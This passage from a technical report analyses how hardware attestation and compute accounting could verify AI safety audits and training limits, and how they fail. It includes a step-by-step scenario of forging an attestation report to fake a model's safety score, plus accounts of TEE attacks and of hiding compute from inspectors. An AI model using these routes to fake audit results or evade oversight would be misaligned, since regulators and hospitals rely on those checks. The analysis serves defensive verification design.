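To ensure hidden work stays below the threshold for a year, the inspector would have to account for all but about 0.3% of the data centre's full-speed capacity, or 0.8% at the lower efficiency. In a data centre ten times the size, the permitted error would be a tenth as large. Few inspection methods are likely to be that precise on their own.

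Proposals for compute accounting therefore combine several kinds of measurement. Counters on the chip can record how much work it has done, and the inspector can compare the total with the amount declared. But detailed counters can reveal secrets from inside a TEE, because the amount of work sometimes depends on the data. Researchers have used performance counters this way against AMD's SEV-SNP, so a treaty might have to restrict the counters to coarse totals.

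Meters outside the chips measure electricity and network traffic, which look different for training and for answering prompts. Suppose each GPU and its cooling use 1 kilowatt, so the data centre uses 10 megawatts and the hidden 1% uses 100 kilowatts. If normal demand varies by several hundred kilowatts a day, the inspector couldn't detect the hidden work from the total. Meters on each rack would give the inspector a better chance of detecting it, especially if a few racks did all the hidden work.

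The inspector could also challenge GPUs at random. In one proposed challenge, a GPU has to do a quick calculation with the weights it is supposed to be holding in memory. If the memory contains something else, the GPU has to fetch the weights first, so its result arrives too late. This would catch an owner who had replaced the declared model, but perhaps not one whose GPU had room for both models.

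An owner can hide spare capacity by overstating how much computing a job needed. Recomputing a random sample of the declared work can reveal such overstatements. To cheat, the owner would then have to keep the declarations, counters, electricity use and challenge results consistent with one another for months.

All these methods start from a list of known GPUs. Chips that the owner never declared could be in another building or country, where no meter or challenge would reach them. Inspectors would have to trace chips from the factory, which may be feasible because only a few companies make them.

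## How much rests on the chip maker?

An auditor who finds the expected value, 33, in a valid report has checked the signature and the number, but not the chip. The auditor still relies on the vendor's claim that the chip measures software correctly, keeps the machine's operator out of protected memory, and holds a signing key that nobody else has.

### Taking the vendor's word

Vendors keep most of their chip designs and manufacturing secret, so an outsider can't confirm that the circuits work as the manual describes. Much of the firmware is also closed source. The attestation report includes the firmware's version number, which helps only if the vendor's code for that version is sound.

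The auditor also depends on how the vendor creates and stores keys. *SoK* (Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues, 2025), a study of confidential virtual machines at Microsoft, Amazon and Google, describes two ways of creating AMD signing keys. An AMD chip can derive a signing key from secrets unique to that chip. Alternatively, AMD keeps a secret seed for each cloud company that enrols and derives signing keys from it, which lets the company move virtual machines between its servers. An intermediate AMD key certifies both kinds of signing key, and a root key that AMD keeps private certifies the intermediate key.

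Amazon uses the seed-based keys for its AMD machines, so a report from one of those machines identifies the cloud company instead of the chip. An auditor couldn't check that report against a list of permitted processors like the one Meta adopted for WhatsApp.

The vendor also decides which certificates to revoke and which firmware versions are out of date, and it may run the whole check as a service. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial platform that rents out computers belonging to anonymous owners. About every 72 minutes, each machine produces a fresh report, which the platform forwards to Intel's verification service, Intel Trust Authority, for a signed verdict. Patidar and colleagues, two of whom work for Intel, state that they trust this service and don't consider the theft of Intel's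 or NVIDIA's root keys. An auditor could avoid the service by running open-source checking software, but would still depend on Intel's chips, keys, and lists of revoked certificates and outdated firmware.

### Vouching for code that never ran

Suppose a corrupt employee at the vendor, or a thief who has stolen the vendor's certifying key, wants to fake the 2% score.

1. The forger creates a new signing key on an ordinary laptop and certifies it as the key of a genuine chip.
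2. The auditor sends a nonce. The forger writes a report containing that nonce, the measurement 33, a current firmware version and an encryption key made on the laptop, then signs it.
3. The auditor finds a valid certificate chain, the right nonce and the right measurement, so it encrypts its 500 questions with the laptop's key and sends them.
4. The forger reads the questions and signs whatever score the provider would like.

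The test program never ran, and no TEE was involved. The auditor can't detect this by checking more carefully, because the false claim comes with a genuine certificate. For this reason, Gloria Z considers the origin of the keys the hardest part of TEE hardware to accept.

A thief who extracts one chip's signing key can also forge reports, but only ones that appear to come from that chip. The vendor can revoke that key if it learns of the theft. Revoking a root key would invalidate the certificates of every chip that depends on it, so a vendor would be very reluctant to revoke one.

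There is no publicly known case of AMD, Intel or NVIDIA certifying a false key. This is only mildly reassuring, because a single forged report would be hard to detect.

### What the cloud company adds

In theory, a customer who trusts the chip maker doesn't need to trust the cloud company. Eisoldt and colleagues examined five services in early 2025 and found that all of them still required customers to trust the cloud company.

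| Service | What the customer could check | What the customer had to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure, AMD virtual machine | That AMD's hardware signed the report | Microsoft's closed firmware and a closed management layer inside the virtual machine |
| Microsoft Azure, AMD containers | The hash of a policy on which programs may run | The closed system software that enforces the policy |
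| Amazon, AMD virtual machine | The firmware, by rebuilding it from public source code | The operating system, which the measurement doesn't cover |
| Google, AMD virtual machine | That the report is fresh | Google's closed firmware and the operating system |
| Google, Intel virtual machine | That the report is fresh, and measurements of the operating system | Google's closed firmware, which records those measurements |

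The closed firmware runs inside the TEE, where it could read the model's weights or the auditor's questions. The customer can compare the firmware's hash with a value from Google, but a match confirms only that Google is running the firmware it intended to run.

Amazon did better on firmware, but its own closed tool modifies each customer's operating system image before launch. The customer can't download the modified image to see what has changed.

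Azure's virtual machine requested the AMD report while loading and stored it, so an auditor couldn't add a nonce later to check that the report was fresh. Microsoft also offered a verification service that checks the report and issues a verdict. The service runs in its own TEE, but its code is closed, and customers can check its measurement only against a value that Microsoft supplies.

A technician who wants to copy a customer's data still has to get past the chip's memory encryption, and tampering with the firmware for every customer would take a much larger conspiracy. Eisoldt and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that, strictly speaking, these services are superfluous because they fail to exclude the cloud company. Four of the study's nine authors also work for a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom, which sells cloud services itself. But their finding that the services don't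 exclude the cloud company is easy to check for each service, and it contradicts how the companies advertise them.

They offer some explanations: governments can compel cloud companies to disclose data (under the US CLOUD Act, for example), few customers could write their own firmware, and many customers want protection mainly from one another and regard the cloud company as neutral. The last explanation may fit the hospital audit fairly well, if the provider and the auditor rent a machine from a company with no interest in the score.

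The services have changed since the study, but not enough to remove the problem. An engineer at Ritual, a blockchain company that uses TEEs, reviews them in the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. Microsoft has published the source code of its management layer, but outsiders can't confirm that the running version was built from it. Google publishes signed copies of its firmware, which outsiders can inspect but not rebuild. It doesn't publish signed reference values for the ACPI tables, the hardware descriptions that led to a high-severity finding in WhatsApp's service.

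In *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI*, the security company CENSUS evaluated Intel TDX with NVIDIA H100s on Google Cloud. It reports that the basic attestation and isolation worked as intended, but it also found the same gap in firmware transparency and warned that vendor-run interfaces add new points of trust.

### One company in several roles

The amount of trust also depends on which company has which job, and whether it cares about the result.

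| System | Whose model | Who runs the machine | Who certifies the hardware's keys | Who checks the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestable Audits prototype | Meta's, openly available | Amazon | Amazon | Anyone, using Amazon's certificate |
| Gemini trial | Google's | Google | Intel and NVIDIA | Google |
| Google's Private AI Compute | Google's | Google | Processor makers, while Google designs the AI chips | Google |

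Amazon could have forged any result in the Attestable Audits prototype because it both made and operated the TEE, Nitro Enclaves. Eisoldt and colleagues left Nitro Enclaves out of their comparison for this reason. But Amazon had no obvious reason to care how a Llama model scored. Its control of the TEE would be more worrying in an audit of one of its own models or a competitor's.

One practical advantage of the arrangement is that a Nitro report is a single signed document with one certificate chain. The Ritual engineer considers Nitro the cleanest of the three large companies' systems to verify. If an auditor has to trust the operator anyway, relying on fewer certificates and services reduces the chances for mistakes.

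In the Gemini trial, Google had a stake in both the score and the secret prompts. Intel and NVIDIA supplied independent evidence about the hardware, but AVERI, the outside evaluator, relied on Google to check that evidence. AVERI could reduce this dependence by checking Intel's signature itself, but it would presumably still depend on Google's firmware and on the uninspected Gemini code.

The service used in the trial produces a verdict signed by Google, which ties the machine to Google's data centres. Intel's signature can't do this. An ordinary Intel report from Google Cloud isn't signed by Google, so the auditor can't tell it from a report by the same type of chip running Google's published firmware in someone's basement. Google's signature is good evidence if the auditor fears an outsider, but much weaker if the auditor fears Google.

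A regulator deciding whether a company may release a dangerous model should probably not let that company run the machine and verify the evidence.

Independent reviews help with some of this, but they tend not to examine the chip. Ten consultants from NCC Group spent 100 person-days reviewing Google's Private AI Compute. In the report on that review, Anderson and colleagues list the phone apps and Google's confidential computing platform, which is based on AMD SEV-SNP, as out of scope. They explain the isolation that such hardware is supposed to provide, but they didn't test it. Eisoldt and colleagues likewise assume that the hardware works correctly and exclude side channels. A hospital could read several favourable reviews of an attested service, none of which examined the processor.

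### The record of hardware flaws

Academic researchers have found serious flaws in every generation of AMD's and Intel's server TEEs that they studied closely. Attackers need physical access to the server to exploit some of these flaws, but for others they need only control of the software that the cloud company runs on it.

BadRAM, published in December 2024, is a physical attack on AMD's SEV-SNP that needs less than $10 of equipment, according to SecurityWeek. Wilke, one of its discoverers, explains in a doctoral thesis that the team used it to forge attestation reports. Intel's SGX and TDX resisted the attack because they run a relevant check at startup. Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-3015, December 2024* lists AMD's third- and fourth-generation EPYC processors as affected. AMD rated the flaw 5.3 out of 10 in *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing*.

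Three more physical attacks followed in the autumn of 2025. WireTap and Battering RAM worked on servers with an older type of memory, and TEE.fail worked on current servers. The TEE.fail equipment cost under $1,000, according to SecurityWeek. The attack also affected NVIDIA's GPU attestation, because that attestation relies on the TEEs in the servers' processors.

The table includes these attacks and several later ones.

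| Flaw and date of publication | Access and budget | Guarantee that failed | Products | Vendor's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM, December 2024 | Usually physical access, under $10 | Integrity, including attestation | AMD EPYC, third and fourth generation | Rated it medium severity |
| Microcode signature flaw, February 2025 | Administrator access | Confidentiality and integrity | AMD EPYC, several generations | Rated it high severity and issued fixes |
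| WireTap, September 2025 | Physical access, under $1,000 | Attestation | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon | Out of scope |
| Battering RAM, September 2025 | Physical and privileged access, cost not given in the vendors' notices | Confidentiality and integrity | AMD SEV-SNP, and Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon | Out of scope, and AMD plans no fix |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Physical access, under $1,000 | Confidentiality and attestation | Intel Xeon from the fourth generation to Xeon 6, AMD SEV-SNP, NVIDIA's GPU attestation | Out of scope for Intel and AMD, and AMD plans no fix |
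| Fabricked, April 2026 | Control of the host's software, no physical access | Confidentiality, integrity and attestation | Some AMD Zen 5 processors | Fixes issued or planned |
| Coherency flaw, June 2026 | Control of the host's software | Integrity | AMD EPYC, fourth and fifth generation | Issued fixes |
| Security processor flaw, August 2026 | Physical access, cost not given | Possible control of the chip's security processor | AMD EPYC, third to fifth generation | Out of scope, but issued fixes |

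AMD and Intel refuse to treat the memory attacks as security flaws because, they say, they never promised to stop them. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that such physical attacks remain outside the scope of the company's protection. AMD gives the same reason in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), its reply to Battering RAM, and in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), its reply to TEE.fail.

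This position is consistent with the vendors' technical documents, and a firmware update apparently couldn't repair the weakness in chips already sold. But the position leaves a gap for anyone who relies on attestation to check on a machine's owner. The forum post by Ritual's engineer describes how TEE.fail forged an Intel TDX report with nonsensical measurements. Intel's standard check accepted the report at the highest trust level, "UpToDate".

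A forged report also endangers machines that nobody has tampered with. If an auditor accepts reports from any genuine Intel chip, an attacker needs to extract the key from only one such chip, anywhere in the world, so the auditor's security depends on the least protected chip of that type.

This makes it hard to accept Patidar and colleagues' assumption that Intel's memory protection still holds when anonymous owners have full physical control of their machines. Their paper appeared nine months after TEE.fail. They tie each virtual machine to its owner's internet address and repeat the attestation regularly, but neither measure would help if the owner could forge the reports.

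The flaws that need no physical access are more serious in another respect, because vendors promise to stop a hostile cloud host. Tom's Hardware reports that Fabricked gave a malicious host full read and write access to protected memory in every attempt, and could forge attestation reports. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* rates its severity 5.9 out of 10.

Such scores can mislead an auditor because they are lower when an attacker needs administrator access. That makes sense for ordinary servers, where few people have this access, but in an attested audit the party under suspicion often has it from the start.

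AMD has also fixed other flaws of this kind, including RMPocalypse, which The Hacker News (2025) attributes to researchers at ETH Zurich, and one described in AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability*. But in *SNPeek* and *TDXRay*, AMD dismisses two recent side-channel studies as covering known behaviour outside its threat model, although it points to features in newer chips that address part of the problem.

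The larger number of AMD entries doesn't show that Intel's chips are safer. AMD publishes detailed notices, researchers choose which products to study, and the TDXRay study was on Intel's hardware.

### Patches, guards and reputations

For most of the software flaws, a reasonably good remedy is for the vendor to issue new firmware and the auditor to reject any attestation report that gives an older version. AMD's May notice (2026) makes this easier by listing the version values that a patched machine should show in its reports.

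The auditor has to know exactly what to check. According to AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), the fix for one processor family doesn't change the boot loader's version number, and a separate status bit indicates the fix instead. Software that compares only version numbers could fail to distinguish a patched machine from a vulnerable one.

AMD issued the first fixes for that flaw in November 2025 and published its notice nine months later, in August 2026. The gap for the coherency flaw, described in AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access*, was more than six months. The delay gives computer manufacturers and cloud companies time to install the fixes before attackers learn about the flaw. But an auditor who waits for public notices may accept vulnerable machines for months, so it is safer to demand the newest firmware as soon as it appears.

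The main defence against physical attacks is the data centre's physical security. Ritual's engineer describes armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of access control at Google's data centres, with comparable protection at Amazon and Microsoft. The engineer says the TEE.fail attack takes about 15 minutes once someone has access, so protection depends on keeping attackers out.

Flashbots, which runs blockchain software in TEEs, made this argument when the TEE.fail researchers used one of its systems in their demonstration. Flashbots pointed out that the researchers had attacked a test copy in a laboratory and that it restricts how operators run the real system. According to the engineer, every affected network that published a response either already had such restrictions or added them.

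A signed statement of who controls a chip would help auditors apply the same rule. Intel has published a specification, Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which a data centre's operator signs the identity of each processor it controls. Its tools weren't available when the engineer wrote the post, and AMD had announced no equivalent. Auditors would also have to trust the operator who signs.

Commercial incentives protect customers too. The forum post quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on this technology at Google, as arguing that a cloud company wouldn't order staff to steal from customers because a single whistleblower could destroy the business. A chip maker caught certifying false keys would face similar losses. The risk seems a strong deterrent against routine cheating, but Gloria Z notes that companies gain little extra business by making their products withstand the most extreme adversaries.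 Customers may also never notice when a company neglects updates or ignores a revoked key.

### Three adversaries

These defences work very differently depending on whom the auditor fears.

The first threat is a dishonest employee of the cloud company who wants to copy the provider's weights, and TEEs are well suited to it. Administrator access shouldn't be enough on a fully patched machine, unless the employee knows of an unpublished flaw. A physical attack would require bringing equipment past the guards and attaching it to the right server unnoticed. The main risks are old firmware and lax physical security.

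A company that audits its own model on its own servers is much harder to stop from faking a report. The guards work for the company, and $1,000 is little compared with the value of a good safety score. The company could sign the false report with a key taken from another accepted chip, without attacking the audited machine. But it would need some skilled employees to take part and stay silent, which may deter a company that would otherwise only exaggerate its results. Attestation would still catch honest mistakes, such as loading the wrong version of the model.

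The auditor can make deliberate forgery harder by running the test in a data centre that the provider doesn't control and accepting reports only from listed chips there. The provider would then have to trust the data centre's operator with its weights. Confidential computing reduces the risk that the operator could steal them, but TEE.fail shows that it can't eliminate that risk.

A state that possesses the chips can ignore almost all of these obstacles. It can take as long as it likes, use far better equipment than researchers with $1,000, and order its employees to keep quiet. It may also have power over the vendor. Ritual's engineer suggests that a government could secretly compel Intel or AMD to hand over key material, and notes that in 2023 the United States issued more than 11,000 national security letters, which demand records and forbid the recipient to tell the customer. The engineer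 calls the suggestion speculative because it assumes the vendors keep the relevant keys, and gives no example of a letter being used this way.

The possibility alone could undermine a treaty. Gloria Z argues that it would probably be unacceptable to rely only on vendors from one country, and AMD, Intel and NVIDIA are all American. Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit AI training and to verify the limits with these chips. Even with a valid signature, Chinese inspectors would have to consider whether Washington could have obtained a certifying key and forged reports from American data centres, and American inspectors would have to consider whether Chinese engineers had extracted keys from the chips in Chinese data centres.

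## Can the evidence be made independent of any one chip maker?

Someone who steals AMD's certifying key can forge reports from AMD chips, but not from Intel's. An auditor who can compare evidence from several vendors is therefore harder to deceive than one who relies on a single company. The immediate practical obstacle is that the vendors' reports have different formats.

### A common format

*They don't care about this* (2026), a study of whether outsiders can reproduce TEE software, explains that Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP each report a single measurement, while Intel TDX has five measurement registers, four of which software can update while the machine runs. For the same test program, an auditor might expect the value 33 from an AMD SEV-SNP machine and five different values from an Intel TDX machine.

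The IETF's *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) defines a common vocabulary for attestation systems, including a name for each party's role.

| Role | Job | In the hospital audit |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces the evidence | The rented machine |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's hardware | The chip maker |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the correct measurements | Whoever builds the test program |
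| Verifier | Checks the evidence and issues a result | The auditor's software or an outside service |
| Relying party | Makes a decision based on the result | The auditor or the hospital |

In the "passport model", the machine sends its evidence to the verifier, gets a signed result, and can show that result to anyone. In the "background-check model", the relying party receives the evidence and forwards it to the verifier, as an employer checks an applicant's references. A relying party such as a hospital that uses the passport model only needs software that can read the results, so a common format matters more for results than for evidence.

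None of this removes the need to trust the manufacturer, whose key the verifier stores as a "trust anchor". Birkholz and colleagues call the method of validating the machine's signatures critical to security, but they don't standardise it.

In April 2025, the IETF published a common format, the Entity Attestation Token (EAT), in *RFC 9711* (Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues, 2025). An EAT is a signed list of named claims. A short example in the document contains a nonce, a device number, a manufacturer number, and the name and version of the device's software. The same format can carry both a device's evidence and a verifier's results.

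Vendors may add their own claims to an Entity Attestation Token (EAT), and software normally ignores any claim it doesn't recognise. This could be dangerous in an audit, because the checking software might skip a vendor's claim that a patch is missing. The parties can avoid this by agreeing on a "profile" that specifies which claims a token needs. The EAT standard also sets no minimum level of security. A tamper-resistant chip may protect the signing key, or ordinary software may be its only protection. In either case, the device manufacturer sets up the key.

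The main server TEEs don't yet produce their evidence in this format, according to *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026). Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP use their own binary formats, and NVIDIA's GPUs use another protocol. Cloud companies add further layers. Trustee, an open-source verifier, treats TDX machines on Microsoft's Azure as a separate platform from ordinary ones, and does the same for SEV-SNP.

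### Sending the checking software with the evidence

Trustee has 11 separate pieces of code for checking different platforms. They all run with the verifier's full privileges, so a bug in the code for a rarely used chip could compromise the checks on every other chip. The operator also has to update the verifier before it can accept a new kind of evidence.

TrustMee moves this code into a small program that the machine identifies when it sends its evidence.

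1. The machine sends its evidence in the vendor's format and names the checking program, or attaches a copy.
2. The verifier hashes the checking program and notes who signed it, if anyone did.
3. The verifier runs the program in a sandbox, with a limit on computing time. Programs from unknown signers also get no network access.
4. The program checks the vendor's signatures and translates the evidence into a list of claims.
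5. The verifier compares the claims with its policy, confirms that the policy allows this checking program, and signs a result based on EAT.

The machine being checked therefore selects the program that checks it. A malicious program could approve anything, so the last step is essential. The verifier must also select its policy without relying on the program's output. Otherwise, a program could falsely report that it had checked an Intel machine, and the verifier would judge its claims by the rules for Intel.

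Sadri Sinaki and colleagues tested TrustMee with evidence from SEV-SNP, TDX and SGX. Once the checking program was loaded, SEV-SNP checks took 3.67 times as long as in Trustee. This fell to 1.47 times as long, an increase of less than 3 milliseconds, when the verifier did the cryptography outside the sandbox. TDX and SGX checks were 3.3% and 6.7% faster than Trustee's, but only because the team replaced Intel's checking library with a faster one. The same library was about three times as fast without the sandbox. None of these delays would matter in an audit that takes hours.

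TrustMee lets a verifier support a new chip without adding privileged code, and the hospital can see from the signed result which checking program the verifier used. But Sadri Sinaki and colleagues assume that the TEE is sound and that nobody has compromised the vendor's keys, so a forged report with a genuine certificate would pass. They also leave open how a verifier should decide which signers to trust. They expect the TEE vendor to sign the checking program in most cases, so the auditor may rely on the vendor for both the key and the code that checks it.

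### Repeating the audit on several makes

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running every step of an audit on TEEs from several manufacturers, though they haven't built this. It would protect a score if a vulnerability were later found in one manufacturer's chips. For example, if researchers broke AMD's chips in June, a score from March would still be backed by Intel's attestation.

The protection this gives depends on what the relying party demands. The table extends the earlier example of three makes to *n* makes, each with an independent probability *p* that an attacker has broken it. The 10% figure is still only illustrative, because nobody knows the real probability.

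| What the relying party accepts | Chance that an attacker can forge the score | With *n* = 3 and *p* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Only a score on which all makes agree | pⁿ | 0.1% |
| A score on which at least two of the three agree | 3p²(1 − p) + p³ | 2.8% |
| A report from one make, chosen in advance | p | 10% |
| Any valid report it receives | 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ | 27.1% |

Schnabl and colleagues describe their suggestion as "trust any", which a careless hospital could take to mean the arrangement in the last row. If the hospital accepts whichever report the provider sends, the provider only has to break the weakest make of chip, and extra vendors make forgery easier. To avoid this, the hospital would have to choose its vendor in advance or insist on seeing all the reports.

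Requiring all three makes of chip to agree protects best against forgery, but it also lets an attacker who has broken any one of them block an honest score by producing a different score. The chance of that is 27.1% in this example. Under the two-out-of-three rule, the attacker would need to break two makes, which lowers the chance to 2.8%.

The risk of a leak is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, or 27.1%, whichever rule the hospital uses. For small probabilities this is close to *n* times *p*, so using three makes of chip instead of one almost triples the risk.

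To expose fewer questions, the auditor could run all 500 on one make, wait for the signed answers, and then repeat a random 50 on another make. If an attacker had changed 15 answers on the first machine, the chance that at least one was among the 50 would be about 80%. This would work only if both machines normally gave the same answers. It also wouldn't protect the weights, because both machines would need the whole model.

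### Flaws that several makes share

The 0.1% figure assumes that breaking one maker's chips doesn't help an attacker break another's, which is too optimistic. TEE.fail, for example, affected Intel, AMD and NVIDIA. The audits would probably also use the same test program, and perhaps the same checking software or the same data centre and guards.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that a single flaw breaks every make of chip at once, and that otherwise each of the n makes can be broken independently with probability p. The chance of forging a score that all n makes agree on is then 0.01 + 0.99 × pⁿ.

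| Makes of TEE | Forgery, no shared flaw | Forgery, 1% chance of a shared flaw | Leak, no shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.9% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.0% | 19% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 27.1% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.0% | 34.4% |

Each added vendor raises the risk of a leak, but no number of vendors can bring the risk of forgery below 1% here. Most of the benefit comes from the second vendor, and a fourth would be hard to justify.

 

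Two products from one vendor shouldn't count as independent sources of evidence, because one can depend on the other. Narayanan, Almási and colleagues explain in *Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs* (2023) that Intel TDX relies on an SGX enclave to sign its reports. An attacker who extracted that enclave's key could forge TDX reports without breaking TDX's own isolation.

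Using TEEs from different vendors does provide some variety. *Crossroads* (2026), a design for moving assets between blockchains, notes that SGX, SEV-SNP and AWS Nitro Enclaves differ in their threat models and exposure to side channels. It still treats TEEs as an optional extra layer, and its main guarantees don't depend on them.

A treaty would also need vendors that answer to different governments, and Intel and AMD both answer to the US government. Arm and the open RISC-V project have their own designs for confidential virtual machines, which chip makers in other countries could use. But each country would then have to load its secrets into a chip that its rival might control, so the risk of leaks would matter more than the risk of forgery.

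Using two vendors' chips in one machine is also different from repeating the audit, because each vendor vouches for a different part of the machine. Intel's verification service can check a TDX virtual machine and an NVIDIA GPU together, as Patidar and colleagues describe. If breaking either part is enough to falsify the score, and each has an independent 10% chance of being broken, the chance of forgery is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. An audit repeated on Intel and AMD processors would probably use NVIDIA GPUs both times, so NVIDIA would remain a single point of failure.

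### Whether different chips give the same score

The agreement rule depends on an honest audit giving the same score on every make of chip. The differing scores in the Attestable Audits prototype don't show whether it does, because Schnabl and colleagues didn't compare TEE vendors.

Small differences are likely because computers round the result of each addition, and different chips may add the same numbers in a different order. Suppose a chip keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. From left to right, it gets 100.4, rounds that to 100, and ends up with 100 again after adding the second 0.4. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. When a model scores two words almost equally, a difference like this can change which one it picks and everything it writes afterwards.

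The parties would therefore have to agree on a tolerance in advance. Suppose the verdicts from two honest machines typically differ on 4 of the 500 questions. The standard error of the difference between their scores is √(0.008 / 500), or 0.4 percentage points, so a tolerance of two standard errors is 0.8 points. An attacker who controlled one machine could then hide four harmful answers and report 1.2% instead of 2% without exceeding the tolerance.

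If the worst of the scores were published, an attacker would have to compromise every make of chip to make the model look safer. A competitor could still make the model look dangerous by compromising just one, so the parties would still have to investigate large differences between the scores.

### Adding a second security chip

A trusted platform module (TPM) is a security chip, usually separate from the main processor, that stores measurements and signs them with its own key. *CCxTrust* (Shang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) combines a TPM with an AMD SEV-SNP processor. The processor measures the confidential virtual machine as it starts, and the TPM stores measurements of the host's software and the programs that run later.

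If the two chips issued separate reports, an attacker could pair a good report from one machine with a good report from another. Shang and colleagues prevent this by placing one report inside the other before the outer chip signs. The combined report needs one request instead of two, and they report that it made attestation 24% more efficient. Their protected version of the TPM was 16.47% slower than a standard one.

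When a machine joins the group, the system also has an "owner certificate authority" check AMD's certificate chain and issue its own certificate, which verifiers rely on from then on. Someone who stole AMD's certifying key could still fake a new chip on a laptop, but the laptop would have no certificate from the owner and no registered TPM.

This arrangement is useful only if someone other than the model provider runs the certificate authority. Otherwise, the auditor would be relying on the company it was supposed to check. Keeping the weights secret also still depends on the AMD processor, and Shang and colleagues exclude side-channel attacks from their threat model.

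The TPM's evidence is not fully independent. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a TPM doesn't collect measurements itself, so another component has to supply them. If that component has been compromised, the TPM will sign false values. Some TPMs are firmware inside the main processor, so the auditor still has to trust the processor's vendor.

Still, a second chip avoids much of the trade-off of repeating an audit, because the weights go into only one TEE. CCxTrust loses part of this advantage because it stores encryption keys in the TPM, so someone who broke the TPM could decrypt the data those keys protect.

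A TPM doesn't always provide a second root of trust. Narayanan and colleagues built a virtual TPM that runs inside an AMD confidential virtual machine, where neither the cloud company nor the guest operating system can alter it. It can record programs that load after launch, which an ordinary launch measurement misses. But a verifier trusts this TPM because an AMD report contains the hash of its public key, so anyone who can forge AMD reports can forge the virtual TPM too. Some cloud companies run their virtual TPMs outside the protected machine, so their customers have to trust the cloud company.

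### Chips that outsiders can inspect

Another approach is to use chips whose designs are open to inspection. OpenTitan is an open design for a security chip, and Caliptra is one for a security block that manufacturers build into larger processors. Tropic Square, a chip company, also develops open security hardware. Gloria Z reports that some open designs have reached commercial products, such as Chromebooks.

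Open designs for a chip's security block let outsiders read how it stores keys and records measurements, but they cover only a small part of what an audit needs. The memory encryption and isolation that protect a model's weights are in the main processor, and the rest of that processor can remain closed even if its security block is open.

The auditor also can't check a chip the way a reproducible build lets them check software, by making their own copy and comparing the two, because they receive the finished chip without its design and can't manufacture another. Inspecting a chip's circuits closely usually means taking it apart layer by layer, which destroys it, and the findings may not hold for the next chip.

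Testing random samples works well against widespread tampering, but it can easily miss a few altered chips, and a forger may need only one. Suppose an auditor destroys 300 chips to examine them and never misses an altered one. If the factory had altered 1% of its chips, the auditor would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If it had altered one in 10,000, the chance would be only 3%. Gloria Z adds that letting an auditor into the factory shifts the trust to that auditor, since everyone else has to believe the auditor's account.

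A vendor that generates a chip's secret key could keep a copy. A physically unclonable function avoids this by deriving the key from tiny, random manufacturing differences between chips. Gloria Z suggests using these functions to tie an identity to a chip without trusting whoever supplied the key.

They would solve only part of the problem. The vendor would no longer need to hold the chip's secret, but someone would still have to certify that a given public key belongs to a real chip. A corrupt vendor could still certify a key made on a laptop.

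RFC 9334 allows a verifier to store the keys of particular machines instead of the manufacturer's key. For example, an auditor could visit the data centre, have each of 100 chips produce its public key, and then accept only reports whose signatures match those keys. A false certificate from the manufacturer would then be useless. The auditor would have to guard its list of keys, repeat the visit whenever the data centre replaced a chip, and still rely on the manufacturer to have built the chips correctly.

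## Can results be verified without trusted hardware?

An auditor who doesn't want to rely on any chip maker has to check the computation directly. The provider could supply a mathematical proof of the score, or someone could rerun the computation on other machines. A timing test can show which model a machine has in its memory, but it can't confirm a score.

### Proving a score mathematically

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) shows how to produce zero-knowledge proofs of benchmark results, so that readers can check a score without seeing the weights.

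1. The provider publishes a hash of its weights, such as 51, which commits it to one model.
2. Software converts the model into a circuit, which is a long list of simple arithmetic steps. It also creates one key for making proofs and another for checking them.
3. The provider runs the model on a question and records every intermediate value.
4. From this record, the provider computes a short proof that weights with the hash 51 turn this question into this answer.
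5. Anyone can check the proof with the public checking key.

Checking every step of the full record would take the reader as long as running the model and would reveal the weights. The provider therefore encodes the record as a polynomial that fails a known equation if any step is wrong. The provider commits to the polynomial, and the reader then tests the equation at one random point.

One random test is enough because two different polynomials agree at very few points. For example, two different straight lines cross at most once. If the reader picks one of 97 points at random, the chance of picking the crossing is at most 1 in 97. Real proofs use more complicated polynomials but around 10⁷⁶ possible points, so a false proof has almost no chance of passing. The provider also mixes in random numbers so that the tested values reveal nothing about the weights.

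For a benchmark, the provider makes one proof for each answer, or for each token in longer answers. It can publish all the proofs, which lets readers calculate the score but also shows them every answer. Or it can make one more proof that checks the others and reveals only the total score. Someone then has to review the scoring code, as with a TEE. If a language model grades the answers, the provider has to prove the grader's computation too.

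The same method can link a later answer to the audited model. The provider can answer the hospital immediately and supply the proof afterwards, an approach South and colleagues call "predict, then prove". To save work, the provider could prove only the answers the hospital challenges.

The main obstacle was the time and storage that proofs required. The largest language model that South and colleagues tested had 250,000 weights, and proving a single token took 2,781 seconds, or about 46 minutes. The key for making proofs was 219 GB. Proving one-token answers to 500 questions one after another would take 16 days, although several machines could share the work. A reader can check the proofs much faster, at 2.69 seconds each, or about 22 minutes for all 500.

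### What a proof hides and what it assumes

The proofs of South and colleagues keep the model's weights secret but reveal its general architecture. They also don't hide the auditor's questions from the provider, because the provider has to run the model on those questions to make the proof.

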